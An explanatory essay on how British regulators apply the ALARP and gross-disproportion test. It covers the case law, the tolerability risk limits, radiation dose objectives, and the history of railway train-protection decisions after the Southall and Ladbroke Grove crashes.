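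In its guide for new staff, HSE said that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people was obviously proportionate, but it did not give the chance of the explosion. If that chance were also 1 in 100,000 a year for 25 years, the expected benefit of preventing the deaths would be about £94,000. The £1 million would then be nearly 11 times the benefit, so it would be far from obviously proportionate.

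The probability is often the least reliable part of the calculation. In its note for inspectors, HSE warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true rate of explosions at the chemical plant is one in 10,000 years, the spending limit rises from £174,000 to £1.7 million. HSE therefore expects companies to test whether different assumptions change the result, especially when they use the calculation to reject a precaution.

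The choice of what to count can matter just as much. UKOPA told HSE that the example left out the cost of cleaning up after the explosion, although HSE's guidance for chemical sites indicated that companies should count it. If the explosion also caused £100 million of damage outside the plant, preventing that damage would be worth another £25,000, which is more than the value of preventing all the deaths and injuries.

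Discounting makes less difference. Economists usually give less weight to benefits that arrive later, and the Treasury's standard rate is 3.5% a year. HSE's effective rate for health and safety was 1.5%, because it expected the value people place on safety to grow by about 2% a year. At that rate, 25 years of benefits count as about 21, so the total in the example falls from £17,400 to £14,400.

Neither HSE nor ONR will accept the calculation as the only argument. A company can't use it to discard established good practice or, ONR adds, to justify poor engineering. The pipeline operators still found the method useful enough to publish their own guide, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), which gives further examples.

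### Where the factors came from

The usual disproportion factors come from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which reported in 1987. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, about 2 if the risk was low and about 10 if it was high.

HSE's major-hazard inspectors use similar numbers. The factor is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for a risk that is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 for one that is almost intolerable. Inspectors use their judgement between those levels. They treat a ratio of 2 as hardly different from 1 because the underlying estimates are so rough.

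These figures are not fully consistent. The note for inspectors sets a minimum of 10 at the top of the range, but in the chemical plant example HSE considered anything above 10 unlikely. A company whose risk is nearly intolerable therefore can't be sure whether it must adopt a measure that costs 15 times its benefit.

HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a disproportion becomes gross, and that it has no formula of its own. Ireland's energy regulator, CER, came closer to a fixed rule. Its *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* defines a "Gross Disproportion Factor", and companies multiply a set value of averting a fatality by this factor. A measure's cost is grossly disproportionate if its cost per death averted exceeds the result.

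### Does the word "gross" belong in the test?

Elliott and Appleby argue that the courts have never supported the gross-disproportion test as firmly as regulators imply. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), the House of Lords considered another miner's death from a roof fall, caused by "slickenside", a rare geological condition that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. The claimant argued that the owner could have propped every roof.

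The Lords rejected the claim. Lord Reid thought that an owner must take a practicable precaution "unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". The danger was very rare, and the props would have been expensive, though not prohibitively. They would have given only partial protection and might have made the miners feel safer than they were. Lord Keith doubted that anyone could decide such cases only by comparing the risk with the sacrifice. According to Elliott and Appleby, none of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion", and three preferred a formula from 1938 under which the cost only had to be "disproportionate".

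The question arose again in the factory noise case. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had held that a precaution could be disproportionately expensive and still be reasonably practicable. Old Square Chambers' *Baker v. Quantum* (2009), a note from the chambers of the worker's barrister, reported her view that the disproportion had to be substantial enough to be "gross" before an employer could omit the precaution. In the Supreme Court, Lord Mance called the requirement of a substantial disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" and said the employer simply had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* took the majority to mean that there must be a disproportion, but it need not be gross. The two dissenting judges kept the stricter test.

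Lord Mance's remark has limited weight as a precedent. He had already decided that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, and he accepted that he therefore did not strictly need to decide what "reasonably practicable" means. The case also concerned the Factories Act 1961, though courts have treated parts of the judgment as relevant to the 1974 Act. Finally, ear protectors were cheap, so the judges did not have to decide whether the duty requires a precaution that costs, say, three times what it is worth.

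But the same is true of *Edwards*. Asquith acknowledged that the court had too little evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice, so it never weighed one against the other. The Coal Board would have lost under either version of the test because it had not weighed them at all. Both sides in the dispute therefore rely on a judge's remark in a case where the word "gross" did not affect the result.

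Regulators still use the "grossly disproportionate" test. ONR's guide, reissued in October 2025, and HSE's guidance both base it on *Edwards* and later rulings. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps the ALARP duty and refers inspectors to ONR's guide for the case law. The British government has also relied on the test before the European Court of Justice, as evidence that employers had only a narrow defence. In November 2025, however, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate" (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*).

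Elliott and Appleby would reduce the criminal standard further. They argue that because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a company should be guilty of a crime only if it refused a measure that was clearly worth the money. They suggest a threshold of about £500,000 for each death averted, which was a third of the official value and implies a disproportion factor below one. But this argument doesn't fit section 40, under which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed people to a risk. The employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more, so uncertainty about costs and benefits counts against the employer.

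### Is a factor above one wasteful?

Economists have a different objection, which would apply even if the law were clear. If preventing a death is worth £2.5 million, a factor of 10 can make a company spend £25 million to prevent one. The same money could prevent ten deaths at, for example, road junctions where improvements cost £2.5 million per death prevented. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public*, a guide to appraising public spending, therefore recommends more consistent values. Officials would then do more about some risks and less about others where the benefits don't justify the cost.

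This objection is strongest when one organisation pays for both kinds of safety. A government that spends less on a reactor can spend more on roads. A chemical company that avoids a £25 million precaution will probably pay its shareholders more or charge its customers less, and neither makes a road junction safer. The money still has some value to the shareholders and customers, however, and the economists argue that they would lose more by paying for the precaution than the neighbours would gain from it.

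One reason for the factor is that the benefits are uncertain. Suppose an engineer's central estimate is one explosion in 100,000 years, but the true rate is equally likely to be ten times lower, the same, or ten times higher. The average of these three rates is 3.7 times the central estimate. A company that used the central estimate would therefore undervalue the precaution, and a factor of about 4 would only correct that error. A factor also compensates for some bias, because the company that would have to pay for the precaution is usually the one that estimates its cost. ONR warns its inspectors to check that companies have not inflated the cost.

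But uncertainty does not explain the whole scheme. HSE already asks for "cautious best estimates" of risk, so adding a large factor may correct for the same problem twice. HSE also raises the factor mainly when the risk is higher, even though a high risk can be well understood. If the factor were there to cover uncertainty, it would rise when the estimate is less reliable, even if the estimated risk is low.

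Another reason for a disproportion factor is that the people in danger are often not the people who save the money. Suppose a different safety device for the solvent tank costs £70,000 and would reduce the residents' risk by an amount worth £62,500. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because society as a whole is £7,500 better off without it. But the company would save the full £70,000 while the residents remained at risk. The company could in theory pay them to accept the risk, but companies rarely do this. A disproportion factor makes the company reduce the risk instead.

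This argument also helps to explain why the factor rises with the risk, since a person who faces a high risk for somebody else's profit has a stronger complaint than a person who faces a tiny one. It explains less well why Locke gives workers a factor of 3 and neighbours at low risk only 2, since workers receive wages from the activity. The argument is also much weaker where the people who pay for the precaution also benefit from it, as when gas customers pay through their bills for safer supplies to their own homes. At a factor of 10, they could pay £25 million for a reduction in risk that they value at £2.5 million.

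## How did regulators choose the numbers for intolerable and broadly acceptable risk?

The disproportion factor depends on how close a risk is to being intolerable, so someone has to decide where intolerable risk begins. Before the Sizewell B inquiry, officials mostly left such questions to experts. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public from nuclear power. He thought the decision should be based on public opinion, and that people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety regulation worked.

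Some experts had argued that ordinary people couldn't grasp the figures, or only wanted to hear that there was no risk, and that publishing them would provoke objections. HSE published them anyway in a 1988 document, invited comments and printed all the replies. Michael Barnes then examined the document at a public inquiry into another proposed reactor, at Hinkley Point, and HSE revised it in 1992. In 2001, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses, HSE extended the approach to all workplace hazards.

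The word "tolerable" was a deliberate choice. In HSE's usage, people tolerate a risk when they put up with it for some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further if possible. They accept a risk when they are content to take it as it is.

### Three regions

The tolerability framework divides risks into three regions. In the top region, HSE rules out the activity however large its benefits, unless somebody can make it safer or there is an exceptional reason to allow it, such as a rescue by the emergency services. In the middle region, people tolerate the risk in return for benefits such as jobs and electricity, provided the dutyholder keeps it ALARP and reviews it periodically. In the bottom region, the risk is broadly acceptable and HSE doesn't usually require further action to reduce it.

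HSE set a limit on risk and compared costs with benefits below it, because it saw problems with using either method alone. A limit protects every individual, but regulators who rely on it tend to plan for unrealistic worst cases and demand precautions that cost far too much. Comparing costs with benefits avoids that waste, but without a limit it could leave a few people in great danger if everyone else gained enough.

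The table lists the boundaries. The last column compares each one with a 40-year-old British man's chance of dying from any cause within a year, which was about 1 in 600 in 1992.

| Boundary | Chance of death per year | What HSE compared it with | Size relative to the man's overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable for workers | above 1 in 1,000 | The most dangerous jobs that large groups of people do | 60% |
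| Intolerable for the public | above 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the workers' limit | 6% |
| Broadly acceptable for both | below 1 in 1 million | Fatal accidents with gas or electricity at home | 0.06% |

### Miners, roofers and everybody else

To set the limit for workers, HSE looked for the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily ran. It found that offshore oil workers, coalface miners and roofers had roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work each year, although gaps in the statistics made this hard to estimate. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced a higher risk.

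Over a 40-year career, a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to about a 1 in 25 chance of dying from the job. Most workers face a far lower risk. In construction, for example, it was about 1 in 21,000 a year in 1999/2000. The industry's most dangerous jobs were riskier than that average, but HSE acknowledged that its limits "rarely bite". Most companies would meet them without doing anything new, so the ALARP duty is what makes them improve.

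Barnes suggested a second limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a nuclear plant. HSE thought this was useful as a check for managers but not as a limit, because the average depends on who is counted. A company could lower the average by including office staff who are hardly exposed to radiation.

HSE wrote that it "seems clear" that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter than for workers. Workers know about the risk and have some choice in taking it, while a plant's neighbours have no choice and include especially vulnerable people. These are good reasons for a stricter limit, but they would support a factor of 5 or 20 equally well. HSE then observed that the resulting limit, 1 in 10,000, happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. Roads have since become much safer, but the limit has not changed.

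Barnes had proposed 1 in 100,000 for people living near the new reactor. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because new stations could broadly achieve it. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general. So the stricter figure depended on what engineers could build as well as what the public would tolerate.

HSE based the lowest boundary on ordinary behaviour, reasoning that people don't worry about a yearly risk of death of one in a million or change what they do because of it. That is about the chance of dying from an electric shock at home. In 2001 HSE added that the risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, 10,000 times higher. It also noted that electricity saves many more lives than it takes. That is a good argument for people who use electricity, but a family living beside a chemical plant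 may get very little from the plant in return for the risk.

HSE's figure is per year, so it is much looser than the American cutoffs of one in a million over a lifetime.

### The duty below the lowest boundary

In 1992 HSE wrote that below a risk of one in a million, it would not be reasonable to consider improvements that cost anything, which is close to a de minimis rule. By 2001 it wrote that dutyholders still had to reduce risks below this level wherever reasonably practicable.

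ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) states that the legal duty to reduce risk applies in all three regions, and that no law requires a risk to be "tolerable" or "broadly acceptable". The boundaries are a policy that helps inspectors decide where to spend their time. The owner of the buried solvent tank would still have to fit the £50 seal, although an inspector would probably never ask about it. ONR also warns operators not to use its lower levels as design targets, since meeting them doesn't prove that a risk is ALARP.

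Regulators sometimes act below the boundary too. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas was already broadly acceptable, but some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks on heating systems, which put their tenants at above-average risk. HSE took enforcement action because the public was concerned about these cases.

The upper boundary also has exceptions. A nuclear operator can shut down a reactor that is too dangerous, but it has no such option for a building full of old radioactive waste. ONR may let such a store remain above the boundary if the operator shows that it can't reasonably reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan for doing so later. Some radiation dose limits are set by law, however, and operators who exceed them must return to compliance.

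### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on individual risk does not restrict how many people can die in one accident. HSE therefore proposed a separate limit in 2001, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The limit applies to a single major industrial site, and HSE cautioned that it may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

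The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a large group of petrochemical installations stood close to homes. HSE studied the site and prompted safety improvements. After these improvements, it estimated the chance of an accident causing more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

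An advisory committee on dangerous substances later used Canvey to set a limit for transport of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 500 people. HSE's 2001 limit has the same frequency but applies to 50 deaths, so regulators drew two different limits from the same decision. One possible reason is that HSE had treated Canvey as a risk that society had little choice but to accept, and thought people might reasonably demand more safety where they did have a choice. The 2001 limit was meant particularly for risks that people could choose whether to accept.

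To apply the limit to accidents of other sizes, analysts draw a line on a graph, usually with both axes increasing by factors of ten. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill at least that many people. The transport committee sloped its line so that an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be ten times rarer. If HSE's limit has the same slope, it allows accidents with 500 or more deaths once in 50,000 years.

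Suppose a chemical plant can have three kinds of accident. Each year, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fire that kills 10 people, a 1 in 25,000 chance of an explosion that kills 100, and a 1 in 50,000 chance of a toxic gas cloud that kills 1,000. The frequency in each row of the table includes all the larger accidents.

| Deaths | Yearly chance of at least this many | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
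| 10 | about 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 100 | about 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Intolerable |

The plant easily meets the limit for 50 deaths, because accidents at least that large happen only once in about 17,000 years. It fails because of the gas cloud, which is twice as likely as the line allows. The transport committee chose a slope that makes no special allowance for people's dislike of very large accidents. A steeper line would have required those accidents to be rarer.

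A limit for each site also does not cap the risk to the whole country. In the 1988 version of its nuclear document, HSE suggested that a national programme of modern reactors should cause no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. In 1992 it stopped trying to set a national total, because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and governments would approve stations one at a time. ONR now gives each site an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people, including later deaths from cancer. Ten sites at that level would together have a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, and an eleventh would raise the total without any site exceeding its limit.

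### From a chance of death to a dose of radiation

A nuclear operator can't measure whether its routine discharges give a neighbour a one-in-a-million chance of cancer, but it can estimate the dose of radiation the neighbour receives. Regulators therefore convert the chance of death into a dose, which they express in sieverts, a unit that allows for how much harm different kinds of radiation do to the body. ONR assumes a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert for the general population, so the calculation is:

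**0.000001 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, per year**

This is ONR's "basic safety objective" for the public during normal operation, the level below which inspectors generally don't seek further improvements. According to HSE, a passenger receives about the same dose in five hours on a jet. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, which corresponds to a risk of 1 in 20,000, half the general limit for industrial plants.

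The average person in Britain receives about 2 millisieverts a year from natural sources. By the same calculation, this carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, equal to the maximum HSE would tolerate from a plant. In parts of Cornwall, people receive 10 to 20 millisieverts a year from radon in their homes, a risk of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000. The limit on risk from industry can therefore be much lower than the risks people already live with.

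The 5% figure is the least certain part of the calculation at such low doses. Scientists based it largely on people exposed to large doses, including atomic bomb survivors and hospital patients. HSE assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, but acknowledged little or no direct evidence of harm from low doses. HSE also counted all deaths equally, although a fatal cancer caused by radiation typically shortens life by 15 years and a fatal accident by 35. If regulators counted lost years instead of deaths, a risk of one in a million would correspond to nearly 0.05 millisieverts.

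For workers, ONR uses a risk of 4% per sievert. The legal limit of 20 millisieverts a year therefore gives a risk of 1 in 1,250, slightly below HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000. Reducing the risk to one in a million, the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, would mean a dose of 0.025 millisieverts a year, which ONR considers impracticable for people who routinely work with radiation. Its objective is instead 1 millisievert a year, which gives a risk of about 1 in 25,000, or 40 times the broadly acceptable level.

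The objective for workers was 2 millisieverts until 2006. Regulators then halved it because average doses in the industry had fallen by more than two-thirds since 1992, even though ONR says estimates of radiation's danger had barely changed. The new objective therefore partly reflected what good operators had already achieved. ONR put a further edition of its principles out for consultation in 2026.

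### The American goals

America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, published preliminary safety goals in 1983 and, after evaluating them, final ones in 1986. It set the limits relative to the risks that people near a reactor already faced, rather than as a fixed chance of death. Under the final goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of dying from cancer.

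If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, for example, the first goal allows reactor accidents to kill 1 in 2 million. HSE estimated the ordinary cancer risk at about 1 in 300 a year, so a goal of 0.1% would allow 1 in 300,000, about three times HSE's broadly acceptable level. But the two countries' figures aren't directly comparable, because the American goals apply to average risk, while the British figures apply to an especially exposed person.

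The American method adjusts to changes in other risks. If a fall in road deaths halved the overall risk of accidental death, the goal for reactor accidents would become twice as strict, whereas the British limit stayed at 1 in 10,000 as the roads became safer. But the goal would also loosen if the roads became more dangerous, which is a poor reason to accept more deaths from reactors.

The choice of 0.1% was also a judgement. Many people in the industry wanted 1%, which would have allowed ten times the risk. The NRC never made the goals a regulation, but they influenced later rules, including those it uses to decide whether existing plants need safety improvements.

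### Did anyone agree to these risks?

The limit for workers has the best evidence behind it, because large numbers of people did those jobs. But this shows only that they put up with the risk. A miner may have stayed because there was no other work in town, or because nobody had told him how dangerous the job was. The same objection applies to the risk of one in a million. People may carry on as usual because they don't know about a risk or can't avoid it, even if they would object to a company imposing it on them.

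The figures are also more precise than anyone can verify. In one of HSE's examples, a reactor's main water supply fails once in 100 years and its shutdown system fails once in 100,000 attempts. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10 million chance each year that both fail together, but only if nothing can disable both at once. HSE warned against taking such results literally. For safety systems that depended on complex software, it thought nobody could justify claiming a failure rate lower than about 1 in 10,000 per attempt. An overlooked connection between two safety systems could matter much more than whether the limit is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000.

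Layfield wanted these decisions to rest on public opinion, and HSE agreed that experts should not make them alone. HSE consulted widely, and Barnes's inquiry broadly accepted its account of the standards. But inviting comments on a figure is different from getting the consent of the people who will live with the risk. The Canvey decision had more democratic authority because it followed public inquiries and a debate in Parliament, but ministers were deciding whether to tolerate an existing industrial site, which would have been far more expensive to reject than a proposed one.

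## How has the duty worked on railways and at chemical plants?

Rare accidents on railways and at chemical plants can kill many people at once, and British law requires the operators of both to reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The best-documented example of this duty in practice is a train braking system, because British Rail, the state operator, calculated the system's costs and benefits, and two fatal crashes followed.

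Automatic train protection (ATP) continuously monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast or about to pass a red signal. In December 1988 a collision near Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. Anthony Hidden, who led the inquiry, recommended fitting ATP to a large part of the network within five years. The rail regulator acknowledges in *Signalling system evolution and historical context* that ATP would not have prevented the Clapham crash, because the signals were faulty and the driver had not missed a red one.

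### £14 million per life

British Rail tested ATP on the Great Western and Chiltern lines. By 1994 it knew that the technology worked and that fitting the whole network would cost about £759 million over 20 years, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament. StrategicRisk, a trade magazine, puts the expected saving at about 50 lives, at a cost of roughly £14 million each. At the time, the official value of preventing a death was about £700,000 on the roads and £2 million on the railways.

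ATP therefore cost about seven times the railway value. It would have passed under a disproportion factor of 10 but failed under a factor of 2 or 3. The lower factor was easier to defend because the risk to each passenger was far from intolerable. The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that the accidents ATP could prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). In March 1995 he rejected installing ATP across the whole network, on advice that other safety measures would save more lives for the same money.

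British Rail had cheaper ways to save lives. In *The Toss of a Coin*, a memoir on the website ABCtales, a former member of its safety directorate recalls ranking safety schemes by cost per life saved. Most cost either less than £2 million or more than £10 million per life. Training, better supervision and clearing rubbish from beside the track were among the best value, while some recommendations from the inquiry into the King's Cross underground fire cost over £100 million per life.

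The calculation was weakest in its treatment of very large accidents. The worst crash that ATP could have prevented, at Paisley in 1979, had killed seven people. British Rail said in its report that a death toll ten times higher was "all too easy to envisage", but that there was no ready way to quantify this. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) criticises the railway for leaving such accidents out of its calculations.

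### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

In September 1997 a Great Western high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall, west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The train had ATP on board, but it was not in use. The driver's older warning system, which sounds an alarm in the cab, was switched off because of a fault. The inquiry found that running trains without the alarm was not uncommon, according to Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems*. Great Western had been recording almost ten alarm faults a week.

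Southall is therefore poor evidence against the 1995 decision. The company already had equipment that would have prevented the crash but failed to maintain and use it.

The Ladbroke Grove crash is much better evidence. In October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal near Paddington station and collided with another train, killing 31 people. Automatic train protection (ATP) would have prevented the crash. According to The Independent's report from the inquiry, Thames Trains had calculated that fitting ATP would cost £5.26 million over 20 years and save one life, and this reasoning was called a "cold, distasteful valuation of human life" at the inquiry.

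After the crash, Andrew Evans, an economist who had studied the 1995 decision, told BBC News (1999) that it was still correct. A rough calculation gives his view some support. Southall and Ladbroke Grove killed 38 people in the five years after the decision. Even if deaths had continued at that rate for 20 years, which assumes the worst few years were typical, ATP would have saved about 150 lives at £5 million each, two and a half times the railway value.

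Riddington and colleagues reached a different answer for the line from Paddington to Didcot, where both crashes happened. They simulated 25 years of accidents on it 1,000 times, drawing the number and severity of accidents at random so that some runs included a catastrophe. ATP was worth its cost in more than half of the runs. But averaged over many runs, a simulation gives the same result as an ordinary calculation with the same inputs, so much of the disagreement must come from their inputs, which included a higher value of life and a chance of very large accidents. The line was also among the places where ATP would bring the most benefit. Mawhinney had accepted in 1995 that ATP might be justified on parts of the network, and a single calculation for the whole country would not show those parts separately.

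### The cheaper system

When the government rejected ATP, it asked the railway to find something less expensive. The result was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which acts only at particular places. As a train approaches a red signal, it crosses a loop on the track that starts a timer. If the train reaches a second loop before the time runs out, it is going too fast, and TPWS applies the brakes. Another pair of loops at the signal stops any train that passes the signal at red.

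The basic version of the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) could stop a train travelling at 74 mph within the usual 200-yard safety margin if the train had good brakes, but about a third of the network allowed speeds above 75 mph. TPWS would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash but not the one at Southall. Railtrack, the company that took over the tracks, expected it to prevent about 65% of accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at 20% of the cost of Automatic Train Protection (ATP).

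Ministers made train protection compulsory in the summer of 1999, a few months before the Ladbroke Grove crash. The regulations required Automatic Train Protection (ATP) where reasonably practicable and the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) everywhere else (Hansard, 2002). After the crash, Railtrack promised to finish the installation a year early, in 2003.

The official estimate for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) was £4.6 million to £6.5 million per life saved, according to a 1999 BBC News report. HSE's assessment of the regulations valued preventing a death at £2.65 million (Hansard, 2002), so TPWS was expected to cost about twice what it was worth. That was not grossly disproportionate, so TPWS was still compulsory under the test. But the design became more complicated and the price rose. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, later put the cost at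 £550 million, and his figures imply nearly £11 million per life saved.

### Did public reaction override the calculation?

The table compares Evans's figures for the two British systems with official estimates for Positive Train Control, the American equivalent of ATP.

| | ATP, Britain | TPWS, Britain | Positive Train Control, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million | $13.2 billion |
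| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25 million | £59 million | $473 million |
| Value of damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million | $201 million |
| Safety benefit for each pound or dollar spent | 12p | 18p | 5 cents |
| Did the government require it? | No | Yes | Yes |

The columns use different years, discount rates and values of life, so small differences between them mean little. All three systems cost far more than their safety benefits are worth, yet governments required two of them. Congress ordered the American system in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people. The Federal Railroad Administration wrote that Congress had "in effect set its own value" on the system. The United States has no ALARP duty for railways, so the British test cannot be the only reason governments overspend on preventing train crashes.

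Evans's explanation is that once a device exists that could prevent a known kind of accident, nobody wants to be the person who refused to buy it. John Uff and Lord Cullen, who held a joint inquiry into train protection after the two British crashes, concluded that cost-benefit analysis should not be the only criterion, because the public finds some accidents so abhorrent that ministers must prevent them at almost any cost. They also found that companies could not impose measures on one another that were not reasonably practicable. Only a new law, with public money to pay for the equipment, could impose such measures.

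The public may not have wanted a higher value placed on preventing railway deaths. People surveyed about their own priorities valued preventing a death on the railway about as highly as preventing one on the road, even after the Ladbroke Grove crash. On average, they also put no extra value on preventing deaths in large accidents. By 2002, HSE had stopped encouraging a higher value for preventing railway deaths.

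Riddington and colleagues cite other research in which people did care more about disasters and about risks they could not control. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argues that a poor ratio of benefits to costs can't by itself show that a safety rule is irrational. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006), he writes that the usual calculations give too little weight to what causes a hazard. On this view, a death that follows from a company's choice might reasonably matter more than one that follows from bad weather, even if a survey about numbers of deaths doesn't show this.

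The calculation had more influence when the sums were larger. Shortly after Ladbroke Grove, the deputy prime minister, John Prescott, said that "finance isn't a problem" (BBC News). Uff and Cullen then recommended that every train running above 100 mph should have the new European version of ATP by 2010. An industry report in 2002 put the cost of an accelerated programme at £75 million per life saved, since TPWS would already have prevented most of the deaths. It added that disruption would push passengers onto the roads, where more of them would die. The government accepted the argument and did not impose the timetable. (Evans and a colleague later studied a similar measure paid for through higher fares, and found that the shift to cars would have little effect on overall safety.)

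### What happened afterwards

Evans found that by early 2012 Britain had had no fatal accidents of the kind ATP prevents since TPWS was installed. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because such accidents were already rare. If they would otherwise have happened once every four years, there was still about a 10% chance of nine years without one. An article in RAIL magazine cites an industry model's estimate that one will happen about every seven years even with TPWS.

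Full ATP has limits too. In October 2024, on a line in Wales that already had the European system, a train slid on slippery rails near Talerddig, passed the point where it should have stopped and hit another train, and a passenger died.

It is harder to credit ALARP with making railways safer. In Britain, fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 5.5% a year between 1967 and 2003. In the European Union they fell by 6.3% a year between 1990 and 2009, and in Japan train accidents of all kinds fell by 6.5% a year between 1971 and 2006. Countries with different legal tests improved at about the same pace, probably because they were adopting similar technology.

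Britain was reluctant to buy automatic train protection (ATP), but its railway was not unusually dangerous. In 2009 ATP covered 4% of its track, compared with 90% in Germany and 99% in the Netherlands. Yet collisions and derailments killed 4.4 people per billion train-kilometres in Britain during the 2000s, against 6.1 in the EU in 2006–2009. Britain's record at level crossings was good by international standards but did not improve between 1980 and 2009, while American level-crossing deaths fell by 4.6% a year from 1990. The same duty applied to both kinds of accident in Britain, so it can't explain why only collisions and derailments declined.

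### What the rail regulator asks for now

British rail guidance still starts from *Edwards*. According to the International Railway Safety Council (2017), companies measure risk in "fatalities and weighted injuries" per year. British Rail counted a serious injury as a tenth of a death and a slight one as a two-hundredth, and Evans reports that these weights have hardly changed. An improvement that prevents one death, five serious injuries and 20 slight ones every ten years therefore prevents 0.16 fatalities and weighted injuries a year. If preventing a death is worth £2.5 million, the benefit to compare with the cost is £400,000 a year.

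Evans thinks the railway should drop the requirement of *gross* disproportion. The miner's widow in *Edwards* received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices, and Evans suggests the judges had sums like that in mind. The official value of preventing a death in 2009 was about 60 times as much, so the test no longer makes up for a low value and instead adds a margin to a high one. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), replied that Parliament would have used different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test.

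The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) was supposed to last until 2009 at the latest, but the railway still relies on it. The Office of Rail and Road says TPWS reduced the risk so much that fitting the European system purely for safety was not reasonably practicable. The railway is instead installing the European system as old signals wear out, when much of the cost would arise anyway.

This shows how a cheap measure can weaken the case for a better one. HSE tells its inspectors to compare all the options against the same starting point, partly so that a company can't buy the cheapest and then argue that little risk is left to remove. The order of purchase probably didn't change the legal outcome here, because ATP had failed the test before TPWS existed.

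### At least as safe as before

Other European countries have often judged a new railway system by comparing it with an old one. The French rule, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an existing one that does the same job. A new metro may therefore have more door accidents if a large enough drop in collisions makes up for them.

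A German rule allows a new technical system to add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the annual risk of death. That is a twentieth of the death rate for the age group least likely to die, which the rule sets at 2 in 10,000 a year. A 2013 EU regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, gives companies three ways to justify a significant change: follow a recognised code of practice, compare the change with a similar system already in use, or estimate the risk directly.

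Requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the old one avoids having to put a price on life, and it prevents a company from reducing the safety that passengers already have. But the new system doesn't have to be any safer. A railway that replaced its signals in 1995 with identical ones would have met this requirement without ATP, even if ATP had cost almost nothing, whereas ALARP would have required it to buy ATP at that price. The requirement also can't be applied to a technology with no predecessor, and if the old system was dangerous, it allows the new one to be equally dangerous.

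### What a chemical plant has to show

Chemical works and fuel depots that hold large amounts of dangerous substances come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations. Operators must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. HSE interprets this as an ALARP duty, although the wording sounds like a zero-risk rule. The sites with the largest quantities must explain in a safety report how they meet the duty.

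HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, described one way for an operator to show that it has met the duty. The operator lists its dangerous substances and the people who live or work nearby, and shows that its precautions at least match good practice. It then identifies every major accident that could happen and studies a representative selection in detail. For each, it estimates how likely the accident is, how far the fire or gas would reach and how many people it would kill or injure. Finally, it lists further precautions and explains why it has not adopted them.

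Inspectors expect a more detailed case when the risk is closer to intolerable, and they decide as a team whether the case is good enough. They may set a higher disproportion factor if a school or hospital is nearby, because children and patients are harder to evacuate. When the risk is very uncertain, they expect the operator to adopt any measure that looks reasonable, without waiting for better numbers.

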